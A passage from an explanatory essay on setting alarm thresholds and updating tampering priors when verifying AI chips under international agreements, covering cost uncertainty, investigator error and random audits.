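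A minimax rule designed for an uncertain prior can't simply be reused for uncertain costs. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) calls the positions of priors and costs in the formula "deceptively symmetrical". The probabilities of tampering and no tampering must add up to one, but the costs of the two mistakes can both rise at once.

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues focus on the prior because users usually know the costs of their mistakes, but a chip verifier may not. If an investigation costs $1,000, a cost ratio of 1,000 implies that each missed chip does $1 million of harm, and two governments could easily disagree about that figure by a factor of ten. They might spend months arguing about the prior when they actually disagree about the harm from a missed chip.

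Treating every missed chip as equally harmful is also a simplification. One missed chip may do almost no harm, while 5,000 could make a forbidden training run possible. The verifier would then do better to judge all of an operator's alarms together.

### Learning from investigated alarms

Once the verifier starts investigating alarms, it begins to build the tampering record that it lacked. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe a method, developed by Saerens and others, that estimates the prior from new data without knowing which cases involve tampering. Just counting alarms is not enough. In the example fleet, the verifier would expect 500 false alarms and nine real ones, and chance alone would typically change the number of false alarms by about 22 from one round to the next, which is more than the total number of real alarms.

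Investigations distinguish the two kinds of alarm. Suppose the verifier starts with an estimated tampering rate of 1% per operator-year and gives that estimate the same weight as one observed case in 100 operator-years. It monitors all 50 operators for a year and investigates every alarm. Assume for now that this exposes any operator that tampers.

| Result after one year | New operator-year rate | New prior per chip | New threshold score |
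|---|---|---|---|
| No operator tampered | 1/150, or 0.67% | 1 in 15,000 | 2.68 |
| One operator tampered | 2/150, or 1.3% | 1 in 7,500 | 2.50 |

The last two columns apply to operators without a confirmed case. The year's results hardly change the threshold for these operators, but they change it a lot for the operator that tampered. If tampering operators alter 1% of their chips, the prior for that operator's other chips rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the threshold falls to 1.42. Rechecking its 2,000 chips at this threshold would lead to about 154 needless investigations, compared with 10 at the old one. But the average number of altered chips missed would fall from 1.5 to 0.1 out of 20, and the total cost would fall from about 1,550 to 250.

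Similarly, in Howard's nuclear example, the failure of one plant can significantly raise the probability of failure at others in the same group, even if that probability was low to begin with. The size of the increase depends on the spread of the prior, so a verifier certain that the tampering rate was exactly 1% would learn nothing about other operators from a confirmed case at one.

Investigators can also make mistakes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates checking chips for tampering as easy if the chips are already tamper-evident. The first exported chips covered by the Chip Security Act may not be tamper-evident. An investigator who misses a well-hidden alteration will record a real alarm as false, and the verifier will lower its prior when it should have raised it.

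The same thing happens if the check is weaker than the verifier believes. Suppose tampered chips score 2 on average, but the verifier thinks they score 4. At a threshold of 2.58, it expects to catch 92% of tampered chips but catches 28%. If ten of the 100,000 chips are tampered with, it finds about three and concludes there were hardly any others. If it used this result as its next prior, it would raise the threshold to 2.87 and find only two. Each round would make tampering look rarer, even though the operators' behavior had not changed.

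A trial with secretly altered chips, like the one suggested for testing inspectors, can reveal this problem. If only 28 of 100 altered chips raise an alarm, the verifier should correct the score before changing the prior. But real operators may alter chips in a way the trial didn't cover, so the verifier also needs to inspect some chips regardless of their scores. For example, it could choose ten operators at random each year and examine about 280 of each one's 2,000 chips, or 2,800 in total. If examinations never miss an alteration, this gives a 95% chance of catching any chosen operator that has altered 1% of its chips.
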